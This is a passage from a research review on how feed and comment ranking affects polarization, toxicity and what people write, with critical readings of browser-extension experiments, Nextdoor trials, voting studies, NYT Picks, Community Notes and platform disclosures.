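*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger and narrower change over a shorter period. During the same election campaign, 1,256 Americans used X for ten days with an extension installed. It left all their feeds unchanged for three days, then re-ordered the posts in some participants' feeds for a week. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

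In one experiment the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in a parallel experiment it inserted more of them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that, because of concerns about censorship, the team did not remove anything.

Moving hostile posts down cut the number people saw by 91%. At the end, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Adding hostile posts made people 2.5 degrees cooler. Either result alone would be fairly weak evidence, but chance is a less likely explanation for both because feelings moved in opposite directions when hostile posts were reduced and when they were added.

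Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to their own 1.5 points, but the 2.1 degrees is a change in feelings towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 points is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. That gap can also shrink because people cool towards their own side. In the longer experiment, changes in feelings towards each side contributed about equally, and neither change was significant alone.

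An earlier version of the X study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people whose feeds were re-ranked wrote about as many posts and replies as the control group, with no significant difference in likes or time on X either. Those shown fewer hostile posts averaged 42 minutes a day on X, against 47 in the control group, but the experiment was too small to tell whether a drop of that size was real. The researchers did not report whether participants' replies became less hostile.

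### Hiding toxic posts and comments

One extension experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did measure what people wrote. In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads. After a two-week baseline, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants for six weeks. It hid everything that Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, scored above 0.3, roughly the point at which three in ten raters would call a text toxic.

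The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. It never hid participants' own writing, but the average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The toxicity of their writing did not change significantly on YouTube, where people mainly come to watch videos.

Those percentages are relative to a low base, because most comments are not toxic. On Twitter, the average toxicity score fell by 0.019 from about 0.075. If a toxic comment scores 0.80 and an ordinary one 0.02, toxic comments would have fallen from about seven in 100 to between four and five.

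The analysis compares each person with their own earlier behaviour, so the result is unlikely to come simply from rude people leaving. As in Kim and colleagues' survey experiment, some of the effect may come from rude replies to rude comments. A platform that wants less abuse benefits either way. Both experiments suggest that toxic examples do harm, but neither suggests that good examples teach people to write well.

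The effect on how much people wrote is less clear. Total likes, posts and reposts on desktop did not change significantly on Twitter and fell by about 10% on Facebook, a borderline significant result. On their phones, where the extension did nothing, participants posted about 0.9 fewer tweets a day than expected, compared with an average of 2.8. Some may have lost interest in Twitter altogether.

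Hiding toxic content also reduced engagement on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 9% and the number of advertisements people saw there by 27%. People opened the comments under posts 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social networking and messaging sites, where the extension hid nothing. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, toxic posts made participants 18% more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. In a ranking trained on clicks, this effect would raise the scores of toxic posts.

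### A much larger trial that found no change

Two trials on Nextdoor, a network where neighbours use their real names, seem to contradict the finding that toxicity spreads. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) worked with the company to study 100,000 members in each trial. In the first, Nextdoor filtered comments only after someone reported them, which cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, it hid posts and comments from the newsfeed as soon as they scored 0.7 or more for toxicity on Perspective. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

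Neither trial significantly changed how much people wrote or how many of their posts and comments were offensive. Grüning and Katsaros attribute the lack of effect to the method itself, because members don't know that the platform has acted, rather than to a filter that was too weak.

The second trial rules this out less firmly than the 95% suggests, because there was so little offensive content to hide. In the control group, offensive items made up only about 0.13% of the posts and comments people viewed, while the extension on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube hid 6.6%. People also rarely wrote offensive comments, averaging about 0.002 each. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was 0.02 standard deviations, or about half the average for this outcome, so it could easily have missed a fall of 25% or 30% like those in the extension experiment.

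Both sets of results can therefore be right, since hiding abuse may improve what people write where abuse is common but have no measurable effect where it is rare. The Nextdoor trials are more informative about quantity, and give good evidence that silently filtering a few offensive items does not change how much people comment.

### What changing one reader's screen leaves out

A browser extension changes what its user reads but not who reads what the user writes. The 2016 Facebook experiment had the same limit. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, commenters had nothing to gain from a higher bridging score, and most did not know the score existed. The extension experiments therefore could not lead commenters to adapt to the ranking or game it.

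Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough for people to settle into the new ranking, since users usually adjust to such changes within about three months. That may be true of readers, but authors had no change to adjust to, and a longer experiment would not have given them one.

Although Nextdoor ran its own trials, they have a similar limit, because authors were not told that some members could no longer see their posts. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study that suggests notice matters. Authors became less likely to write rule-breaking comments after Facebook removed one of theirs and told them, while hiding comments without telling them had no significant effect. A ranking that authors know about could therefore improve or worsen their writing more than any of these experiments did.

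An extension is also limited to the items the platform sends. The bridging rankings re-ordered about 50 items that Facebook, Reddit or X had already selected, largely by predicted engagement. A platform that ranked by predicted quality could choose those 50 from thousands. It would find better items, but the model's worst errors would also have more chances to reach the top. Good results from re-ordering 50 ordinary comments therefore don't show that a score would work well for selecting from thousands.

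### Whether the effects would grow across a whole platform

Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall more if a platform adopted such rankings for everyone. One of their reasons is that the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The study admitted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some participants saw the usual order most of the time.

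Wider coverage would probably help, but Piccardi and colleagues' experiment suggests a limit. They told participants to use X only through the website and removed nearly all hostile posts from the part of the feed people saw, yet the effect was only about two degrees. But the experiment lasted a week, and longer exposure might have had a larger effect.

The second argument is that people influence one another. Less polarised users share polarising material less often, so their friends would see less of it too. The fall in toxic writing in the extension experiment on Facebook and Twitter supports this. But the starting effect is only 0.042 standard deviations, so even strong influence would leave it modest. If each round of readers passed on 40% of the improvement to the next, the total effect would grow to only 0.07. Reaching 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, would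 require each round to pass on 79%.

People may also resist a change in what they see. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, in which some users received random posts instead of their usual personalised feed. These users saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, so they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. They also used the platform 35% less, probably mostly because the feed was worse. A random feed is a much cruder change than a bridging ranking, but the smaller fall in sharing is still a reason not to assume that each reduction in exposure will lead to a further reduction of the same size.

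Stray and colleagues' third argument, which could matter most, is that journalists, politicians and other prominent users might write more constructive posts if a widely used ranking favoured them. They might also learn to imitate the outward signs of the bridging attributes, for example by opening an attack with a personal story. The second bridging ranking would demote some of these posts because it also penalises outrage and stereotyping, but users could learn to avoid the words that trigger those penalties too.

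Coverage is therefore a reason to expect a somewhat larger effect, and social influence is probably another. Incentives could make the effect larger or smaller, and the available experiments give no estimate of their influence. To estimate it, a platform would have to change the order for everyone in some randomly chosen communities, tell authors what the ranking rewards, and have people rate new comments for months without seeing the model's scores.

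## Studies of how votes and recognition change what people write

Ranking also affects authors, because comments near the top get more likes and replies. The browser extension experiments left these rewards unchanged, but other researchers have studied what people write after receiving votes, editors' picks or replies. Praise and criticism are rarely random, so most of these studies compare similar authors whose comments were received differently.

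### Votes on news comments

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) examined 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013. The comments came from CNN, the political news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

The researchers measured a comment's reception by its share of upvotes, because a survey of crowd workers showed that this share best predicted how people would feel about their votes. Among comments with at least ten votes, those in the top quarter for their site counted as well received and those in the bottom quarter as badly received. Most votes on these sites are positive, so a "badly received" comment could still have many upvotes. The cutoff for the bottom quarter was 73% on CNN and 96% on Breitbart.

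People who attract downvotes may write worse comments, so Cheng and colleagues compared people whose comments were of similar quality but were received differently. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone and used the prediction as a measure of text quality. Then they paired well-received and badly received comments that had almost identical predictions and whose writers had similar numbers of earlier comments and similar shares of upvotes. This gave 35,640 pairs on CNN. The researchers compared the next three comments by the two writers in each pair.

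Text quality fell on all four sites after an author's comment was badly received, but did not change consistently after one was well received. Readers also became harsher towards authors they had voted down. On CNN, when these authors commented again in the same thread, their share of upvotes was 48 percentage points lower than predicted from the wording of their comments.

Authors also changed how often they commented.

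| Reception of the comment | How often the author then commented |
|---|---|
| Bad | 30% more often than before |
| Good | 20% more often than before |
| No votes | 15% less often than before |

People whose comments were badly received were also more likely to stay on the site, and they downvoted others more in the following week. People whose comments were praised did write more often, though the increase was smaller than after criticism. This doesn't fit Cheng and colleagues' own conclusion that praise does not encourage people to write more.

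The matching could have produced part of the fall in quality. Before matching, text quality averaged 0.810 for badly received comments and 0.885 for well-received ones. In the matched pairs, both averaged 0.828, so the badly received comments were better than usual for their group and the well-received ones were worse. An author who usually scores 0.81 and has just scored 0.83 will probably score lower on the next comment, whatever the votes, because of regression to the mean. The same effect should have raised the scores of authors whose comments were well received, but no consistent rise appeared, so it probably explains only some of the fall.

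The text model is also weak. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the real share of upvotes, so they accounted for about 5% of the variation. Two matched comments could easily differ in ways that voters noticed and the model missed, such as sarcasm. Someone in a bad mood might write a sarcastic comment, attract downvotes, and then write more and worse comments even if the votes had no effect. Cheng and colleagues point out that quality also fell in other threads, so a single argument can't explain the result, but a bad mood could last through several threads.

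The slowdown after a comment gets no votes may also occur because such comments are often in quiet threads, where their authors have less reason to return.

### High scores on Reddit and outrage on Twitter

In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about praise. They studied posts, rather than comments, in 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020. They compared people whose post scored in the community's top quarter for the month with those whose post scored in the bottom half. The two groups had similar earlier scores, posting rates and numbers of posts removed by moderators. They then measured how each group changed between the 14 days before the post and the 14 days after it.

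Compared with the other group, people whose posts scored high went on to score 57% higher. They also posted 2.2% more per day, and moderators' daily removals of their posts fell by 2.6%. Both changes were larger for newcomers. Scores on Reddit vary so much that the 57% difference was only 0.14 standard deviations.

Lambert and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign of better posts, but their selection of people could have raised the scores by itself. They included only people who had written no top-quarter post in the previous 14 days. Suppose a top-quarter post, or hit, scores 500 and any other post scores 10. One person has a hit with one post in five, and another with one in twenty. Both average 10 in the 14 days before, because anyone with a hit in that period is excluded. In the 14 days after, the first person averages 108 and the second about 35, although neither has changed.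 People who have just had a hit are more likely to resemble the first person.

This problem affects the scores more than the amount people posted, so the small increase in posting seems more credible. That increase also agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that praised authors wrote more. Successful authors showed little sign of repeating what had worked, since their later posts were slightly less similar to the successful one than expected.

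Praise may encourage particular kinds of writing. Brady and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with a total of 240 participants supported the explanation that this feedback encouraged outrage. People in networks where outrage was already common responded less to feedback, apparently because they could already see what was normal there. An overall quality score could miss a rise in outrage if some outraged comments are well argued and others are not.

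### How one early vote affects later votes

Votes are an imperfect measure of quality partly because voters copy one another, a pattern called herding. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, using a news site similar to Reddit. The five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that the researchers randomly chose 4,049 of them to receive a first upvote and 1,942 to receive a downvote.

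The next person to see a comment with a random extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A random downvote attracted more downvotes, but also corrective upvotes that roughly cancelled them out. Herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, IT, general news or "fun".

The extra upvote seems to have changed people's opinions. The researchers saw the same people vote on many comments, so they could test whether it had instead attracted people who like to upvote. Taylor, one of the researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the treatment brought in more voters but not noticeably different kinds of voters. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar people.

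The site listed comments by time, so a higher position can't explain the result. On Reddit, votes also affect position. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports two experiments run there between September 2013 and January 2014. A random upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11%, and a downvote lowered them by 5%. For comments, an upvote did not significantly change the average score, but a downvote cut it by 37%. In a large thread, one downvote may push a new comment out of the 200 that Reddit showed by default.

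The comment results are less reliable than those for posts. The paper gives the number of comments as 128,316 in one place and 96,486 in another. Each comment was equally likely to get an upvote, a downvote or neither, yet the upvoted group has 35,704 comments and the untouched group only 28,952. That gap is too large to be due to chance. If comments dropped out of the data for reasons related to their votes, the groups are no longer comparable. A few very popular comments also dominate the averages, since most comments received no votes.

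Herding can bias a model trained on votes, because some authors get more early support than others. Suppose comments by well-known regulars and by newcomers are equally good, and both groups would average 10 points without early votes. Friends give an early upvote to 60% of the regulars' comments and 20% of the newcomers', and each early upvote raises the final score by 25%. The regulars' comments then average 11.5 points and the newcomers' 10.5. A model trained on these scores would learn to prefer the way regulars write. More data of the same kind would not correct this bias, although it could overcome the noise if early votes were random.

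If the platform ranks comments by votes, an early lead in votes also brings a comment more readers, whose votes then feed back into the ranking. Hiding a comment's vote count for the first few hours would stop people from copying earlier votes, but its position would still affect how many people saw it.

Herding is also a reason to be careful with studies that use votes to measure the quality of people's writing. A person's later comments may score higher because readers have changed how they vote, even if the writing is no better.

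### New York Times Picks

Editors' picks give commenters a clearer signal than votes because they come from the publication itself. In *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, Wang and Diakopoulos studied 13.2 million comments that the Times published between December 2007 and October 2015. Staff marked 2.5% of them as Picks, and 117,701 commenters received at least one.

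To measure quality, Wang and Diakopoulos trained models to estimate the probability that a comment was a Pick. The models used the comment's length, vocabulary, reading difficulty, tone and wording, its scores from Perspective API, and the number of replies and recommendations it received from readers. They trained the models on 100,000 comments and tested them on another 100,000.

Wang and Diakopoulos also asked crowd workers to rate 100 Picks and 100 other comments from 1 to 5, with five workers rating each comment. Picks averaged 3.8 and the others 3.1, so the workers broadly agreed with the editors. They then chose the model whose scores correlated best with these ratings (0.58). That model was the worst of the four at identifying Picks, with an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.832 for the best.

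The model whose scores best matched human ratings is a sensible choice for measuring quality. But half the comments in this check were Picks, compared with 2.5% on the site, so its scores would probably match people's ratings of ordinary comments less closely. The scores also depend partly on readers' reactions, so they can rise simply because an author gets more attention.

#### Quality after a first Pick

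The median score was 0.353 for the comment before a person's first Pick and 0.363 for the comment after it. This difference is small. A randomly chosen comment from after a Pick would score higher than a randomly chosen one from before it 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. By the sixth comment after the Pick, scores had returned to their earlier level. Later Picks had smaller effects.

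Wang and Diakopoulos compared these authors with people who had never received a Pick but had written a comment with the same score. The comparison group's scores fell slightly instead of rising.

Ordinary regression to the mean can't explain the rise, because Wang and Diakopoulos left out the Pick itself and compared the comments before and after it. Editors tend to pick a person's best comments, so comparing later comments with the picked ones, which had a median score of 0.459, would have shown a fall.

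The rise could still come from which comments the researchers compared. Comments written before a person's first Pick can't be Picks, but the next comment after it can be, and Picks usually score higher. Given the model's AUC, this would explain the whole difference if about 8% of those next comments were Picks. It would explain about a third of the difference at the site's overall rate of 2.5%, but people who have already received one Pick probably get more of them than average. The comparison group doesn't solve this problem because it includes only people who never received a Pick.

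Newcomers may also have affected the result. Someone whose first comment was a Pick has a later comment but no earlier one. People's scores tend to be highest for their first comment on the site and then decline gradually, so newcomers' second comments could raise the median after a Pick. Comparing only unpicked comments by people who commented both before and after a Pick would avoid both problems. Without that comparison, the evidence that a Pick improves someone's writing is weak.

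#### How often people comment after a Pick

The median time between comments was about one day for people who had received a Pick and 14 days for those who hadn't. But people who comment often have more chances to be picked. At a rate of 2.5% per comment, someone who writes 100 comments has a 92% chance of receiving at least one Pick.

Wang and Diakopoulos matched people by the quality of their comments and compared how the time between their comments changed. Those who received a Pick for their first or second comment started returning sooner than matched commenters who did not. Picks for later comments had no clear effect. This suggests that recognition may help newcomers become regular commenters, though editors could also have noticed signs of commitment that the quality score missed.

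#### Effects on other commenters

Replies to Picks scored slightly higher than replies to other comments (0.298 against 0.289). Wang and Diakopoulos suggest that sites should put the highest-quality comments first, perhaps using a model like theirs, because better comments tend to get better replies. Their results support this only weakly. Picks typically score about 0.14 higher than other comments, and in their analysis this difference is associated with replies that score only 0.007 higher. The Pick badge adds less than 0.002.

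*The Impact of Featuring Comments in Online Discussions* (Waterschoot, van den Hemel and van den Bosch, 2024) compared whole threads on the Dutch news site NU.nl, using 143 articles where moderators had featured comments and 66 where they had not. Threads with featured comments received an average of 207 comments after the first featured comment. Threads without them received 126 after a similar time.

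Quality did not improve. The share of comments that a model classified as worth featuring fell from about 14% to between 8% and 9% in both groups. Moderators also rejected similar shares of new comments, and readers flagged similar shares. Any example set by featured comments was too weak to show up in these measures.

The increase in the number of comments may not be due to featuring either. Moderators may have chosen to feature comments in discussions that they expected to continue. The researchers also divided one group of threads at the time of the first featured comment and the other at 123 minutes after publication. A thread whose first featured comment came after 30 minutes would have had more of its active life left to count than a thread divided at 123 minutes.

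### What kinds of comments get replies

Replies are another reward for commenting. In *The influence of the deliberative quality of user comments* (2023), Naab, Ruess and Küchler examined 1,234 comments and 4,145 replies under news posts on the Facebook pages of 14 German media outlets. Trained coders assessed each for respect, reasoning and constructiveness, among other qualities. A respectful comment contained no insults, stereotypes or threats. A reasoned comment gave an argument, a fact, a source or a personal experience. A constructive comment stayed on the article's topic, proposed a solution or asked a genuine question.

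Comments with reasoning drew about 60% more replies than similar comments without it. Respect and constructiveness made no clear difference to the number of replies. Disrespectful comments did not get more replies either, which gives some hope that a thread can be active without rudeness.

Replies also tended to share the qualities of the comment they appeared under. The table shows the chance that a reply in a typical thread has each quality, calculated from Naab and colleagues' estimates for comments with none of the other qualities.

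| Quality | If the first comment lacks it | If the first comment has it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 66% | 77% |
| Reasoning | 31% | 41% |
| Constructiveness | 12% | 33% |

Naab and colleagues found that each quality in the first comment predicted only the same quality in the replies. A reasoned comment, for example, did not attract more respectful replies. They infer that people follow the example they see rather than becoming more thoughtful in general. A ranking model that rewards one quality may therefore not improve the others.

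The pattern for constructiveness may come partly from how constructiveness was defined. A comment on the article's topic counted as constructive, and people who reply to such a comment are likely to stay on that topic. The study also can't show whether a good comment makes people write better replies or attracts people who already write well. About a fifth of the replies came from the person who wrote the first comment, but leaving these out did not change the results.

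The researchers took comments from the top of Facebook's "most relevant" order, which depends partly on replies and likes. The sample is therefore similar to the comments that readers saw, but the results may not apply to comments further down.

### A new scoring rule for Community Notes

The studies so far concern rewards within an existing system, but on Community Notes, a programme run by X (formerly Twitter), the platform changed what it rewarded and told people about it. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes. At first, a note needed about 84% positive ratings to count as helpful. On February 28, 2022, the platform switched to a bridging rule, which favours notes that people with different views find helpful.

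The new rule predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Here μ is the overall average. The model learns the positions from past ratings, and their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. If only one side likes a note, the model can attribute the good ratings to shared views, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to count as helpful. This resembles diverse approval, but the model infers the sides from ratings instead of starting with fixed groups.

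Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared ratings in the eight months before the change with those in the seven months after it. They applied the same model to both periods, so a change of measure could not explain any differences. They also repeated the analysis with only people active in both periods, to check whether the results came from new people joining. A banner on the rating page had explained the new rule, so raters plausibly knew about it and responded.

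After the change, the ratings divided people less neatly into two camps. A measure of this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65, where 0 means that positive and negative ratings follow no pattern and 1 means that the two camps are perfectly separate. It fell to 0.62 among people active in both periods, so newcomers do not explain the result. Ratings also became more negative. The share of rater-author relationships that were mainly negative rose from 32% to 39%, and to 45% among people active in both periods.

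The notes themselves did not clearly improve. Bertani and colleagues had ten people outside the programme judge each of 160 notes. On average, about 58% of them found a note written before the change helpful, compared with 64% for a note written after it. This difference could be due to chance. The number of notes fell from about 1,230 to 1,130 a month, even though the number of raters doubled.

The study had no comparison group, so other events around the same time could have caused the changes. The platform announced the new rule as part of an expansion of the programme, and Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. If people then rated more notes about the war and fewer about American politics, the partisan division could have shrunk under either rule. Following the same people over time doesn't rule this out, and the study did not examine the notes' topics. Polarisation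 also declined gradually over several months, so people may have been slowly adapting or something else may have been changing.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

The studies mostly suggest that people write more when they get attention, even if it is unfriendly. People commented more often after both upvotes and downvotes, posted slightly more after a success on Reddit, and returned sooner after an early Pick. Only authors whose comments received no votes slowed down.

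On content, the studies disagree most clearly about the effect of praise. Cheng and colleagues found that it made no consistent difference to quality, Wang and Diakopoulos found a small improvement, and Lambert and colleagues found much higher scores. These results may differ because the researchers measured quality differently. Cheng and colleagues used only the text, Wang and Diakopoulos combined text with readers' reactions, and Lambert and colleagues relied mainly on votes. The apparent benefit was larger when the measure depended more on readers, which suggests that some of it came from how readers reacted rather than from better writing.

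The evidence that people repeat a specific behaviour is somewhat stronger. Brady and colleagues found that people repeat expressions of outrage, and Naab and colleagues found that replies shared particular qualities with the comments above them. Ranking comments by predicted quality might therefore lead people to write comments with more of the features that the model rewards, without improving the comments in other ways.

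Unlike a downvote, a low rank mostly means that fewer people see the comment. Its author is more like the people in Cheng and colleagues' study whose comments received no votes, and may write less rather than respond angrily. If the model correctly identifies poor comments, average quality could rise because the people who write them would comment less. But ranking could also discourage good commenters whose work the model underrates, especially newcomers, who seem to respond most to early recognition.

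## What platforms report about their own ranking changes

Company reports could show how authors respond when a ranking applies to everyone, which the extension experiments could not. So far, companies have revealed much more about what goes into their rankings than about how those rankings affect discussion.

### Facebook's comment ranking

In 2019, Facebook updated its ranking of public comments, which already combined integrity checks, surveys, interactions and the poster's choices. According to Shen, the update moved up comments that the poster had interacted with, and comments that the poster's friends had written or reacted to. Shen wrote that the update would not make low-quality comments prominent, but did not define low quality or give any results.

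*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites leaked documents about a 2019 Facebook model. The model predicted how ordinary users, rather than trained raters, would answer the question "Was the comment above high or low quality?" More favourable answers were associated with less bullying and incivility and more "love" reactions. The documents also report that models using these surveys "performed well" in languages other than English, but they don't define good performance in a way outsiders could check.

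In 2020, Facebook studied a form of diverse approval for ranking comments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its staff found that content with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than content with engagement from only one side. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more helpful and respectful language. The published summary gives no numbers. It also refers to engagement, which can differ from approval. For example, if angry replies count as engagement, a comment that one side likes and the other attacks also has a diverse audience.

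Facebook's current system includes predicted quality. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, describes four significant predictions about each comment.

| Prediction | Some of the information it uses |
|---|---|
| Whether the comment is spam or abuse | Risky links, how likely viewers are to hide or report it, the author's past violations |
| Whether the viewer will like it | Likes and views so far, how soon after the post the author wrote it |
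| Whether it is high quality | Relevance, effort, humour, insight, respectful tone |
| Whether it will draw meaningful replies | Relevance, how many people have replied, whether it asks a question |

Facebook puts the comments it considers most important to the viewer at the top, then ranks the rest by score. The top comments may include those by the viewer, the viewer's friends and the post's author. Viewers can switch to newest first. In 2019, Pages and people with many followers could turn ranking off for their posts, but Meta now says that profiles with a large following cannot.

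Meta does not publish the weight of each prediction, so outsiders cannot tell how much quality affects the ranking. For example, comment A might have a 10% chance of a like and a quality score of 0.3, while comment B has a 4% chance and a score of 0.8. If the system adds 0.05 times the quality score to the chance of a like, A ranks higher, by 0.115 to 0.080. If it adds 0.2 times the quality score, which would also fit Meta's description, B ranks higher, by 0.20 to 0.16.

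Some of the listed information, such as whether a comment is insightful, is a judgement. Facebook cannot count it as it counts likes, so another model presumably estimates it. Meta does not say whether this is a language model or whose judgements it learned from.

According to Meta's *Low quality comments*, the company demotes comments that contain no words or that contain long stretches of copied text. Instagram ranks comments higher if the viewer is less likely to report them, according to Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system*. This could make abuse less visible, but a model trained on reports also learns from people who report comments to silence opponents. Cunningham and colleagues note that users often report comments strategically and that some platforms therefore limit the influence of reports.

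### Replies on Twitter and X

In 2018, Twitter began ranking replies partly by how their authors behaved. It looked for signs of coordinated attacks and for accounts connected to others that had broken its rules. Low-ranked replies remained available behind a "Show more replies" button. In early tests, abuse reports fell by 8% in conversations and 4% in search.

This approach is harder to game through wording than a text classifier, since polite wording doesn't change an account's connections. But it can rank a good reply low because of who wrote it, and Twitter gave no figures on how often that happened.

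The fall in abuse reports is weak evidence that people behaved better, because readers can report only what they see. Suppose 1,000 people would see an abusive reply and ten of them would report it. If the new order hides the reply from 80 of the 1,000, reports should fall by about 8% even though the reply is just as abusive. Readers still benefit from seeing less abuse. Twitter also did not say how many replies people wrote.

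The fall in reports was small given how concentrated the problem was. BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Is Going To Limit The Visibility Of Tweets* quotes Twitter's statement that fewer than 1% of accounts made up the majority of those reported for abuse. If those accounts also drew most of the reports in conversations, hiding all their replies could have cut reports by more than half. The ranking probably missed many of these accounts, or readers still saw their replies.

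X now appears to use a language model to score replies. In May 2026, the AI company xAI published a new version of the code behind X's main feed. According to xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), it includes Grox, a service for classifying and analysing content. Aras found in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that Grox uses the surrounding conversation to give each reply a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Perspective API did not use this context. The code refers to prompts, the written instructions for a language model, but xAI did not release them, so nobody outside the company can tell what a reply needs to score a 3.

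Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, found that Grox saves its reply scores and spam labels to a shared data store for other parts of X to use. Grox runs separately from the model that predicts likes and other engagement with posts. The published code does not show how X uses the reply scores. The scores have only four possible values, so X would need another measure as well to order a thread of several hundred replies.

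### What outsiders can check

Published code has also become less informative as learned models have replaced written rules. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that readers of earlier versions could see some of X's preferences in the code, whereas the current system's preferences are built into a trained model. To find them, researchers would have to run the production model on many posts, but xAI has released only a small demonstration version.

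Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because secrecy makes a score harder to game. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta says it can safely disclose only so much about how it detects harmful and low-quality content. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the score favours one dialect or political side.

Researchers can sometimes study a ranking without the company's help. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for 11 months and analysed 10,000 of its posts. Posts that received more comments in the previous ten minutes tended to stay in the feed longer and climb higher. The researchers found no significant evidence that a larger share of toxic or removed comments kept posts there longer.

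This method worked because Reddit shows everyone the same r/popular feed. Facebook's comment order depends on the viewer, so an audit would need many volunteers or fake accounts that imitate real users. The r/popular audit covers the order of posts, and Reddit's "Best" order for comments relies on votes rather than predicted quality.

Public information about other sites is just as uneven. Cunningham and colleagues collected descriptions of YouTube's ranking, but these cover videos rather than comments. On news sites, Yahoo! JAPAN and OpenWeb rank comments partly by predicted quality, but neither has published a test that isolates the effect of doing so.

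### An industry review of quality and retention

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on an eight-hour workshop. The 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms and former employees of an eighth. The organisers drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and the group discussed and revised them. The authors then looked for public evidence on each one, including company posts, academic papers and the documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook in 2021.

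The workshop was off the record, which probably made participants more candid, but it also means readers cannot check statements such as "multiple platforms reported" an effect, or learn which platforms disagreed. In Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the review, says he and his co-authors paid special attention to cases where promoting quality was also good for business. The review may therefore make such cases look more common than they are.

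The main finding is that giving weight to quality often increases retention (people keep coming back to the platform), even when it reduces engagement at first. In one experiment, Facebook used fewer quality terms to rank the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

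These delays matter because companies usually test new features for only one or two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels at which a company can use a measure as an objective: the company's overall goals, a team's goals for the next 6 to 12 months, the short test that decides whether to launch a feature, and the formula that ranks items. A team could add predicted quality to the formula and then have to remove it because the launch test counted only clicks. Ravi Iyer, a co-author and former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse results now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

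The Facebook and YouTube results may not apply to comments. In Facebook's experiment, the quality terms with the largest effect were those against clickbait and ad-filled pages. Clickbait disappoints people after they click, so they may gradually learn to avoid the site. A comment's text is usually visible straight away, so it is less likely to disappoint readers in this way. The review also does not report the size of the two-year effect, and retention does not measure whether a discussion is good.

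Many participants said that their platforms had found a negative relationship between engagement and quality. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this is hard to establish from the items users see, because the ranking has already selected them. If engagement and quality were unrelated and a feed showed only the items that were high on at least one of them, all the low-engagement items shown would be high quality, but only some of the high-engagement items would be. Quality would then seem to fall as engagement rose, solely because of the selection.

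Data from outside the companies also link lower-quality news to higher engagement. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. Posts linking to lower-quality news sites drew more engagement than posts by the same user linking to better ones. Because the study compared posts by the same user, the result can't be explained by popular users sharing worse news.

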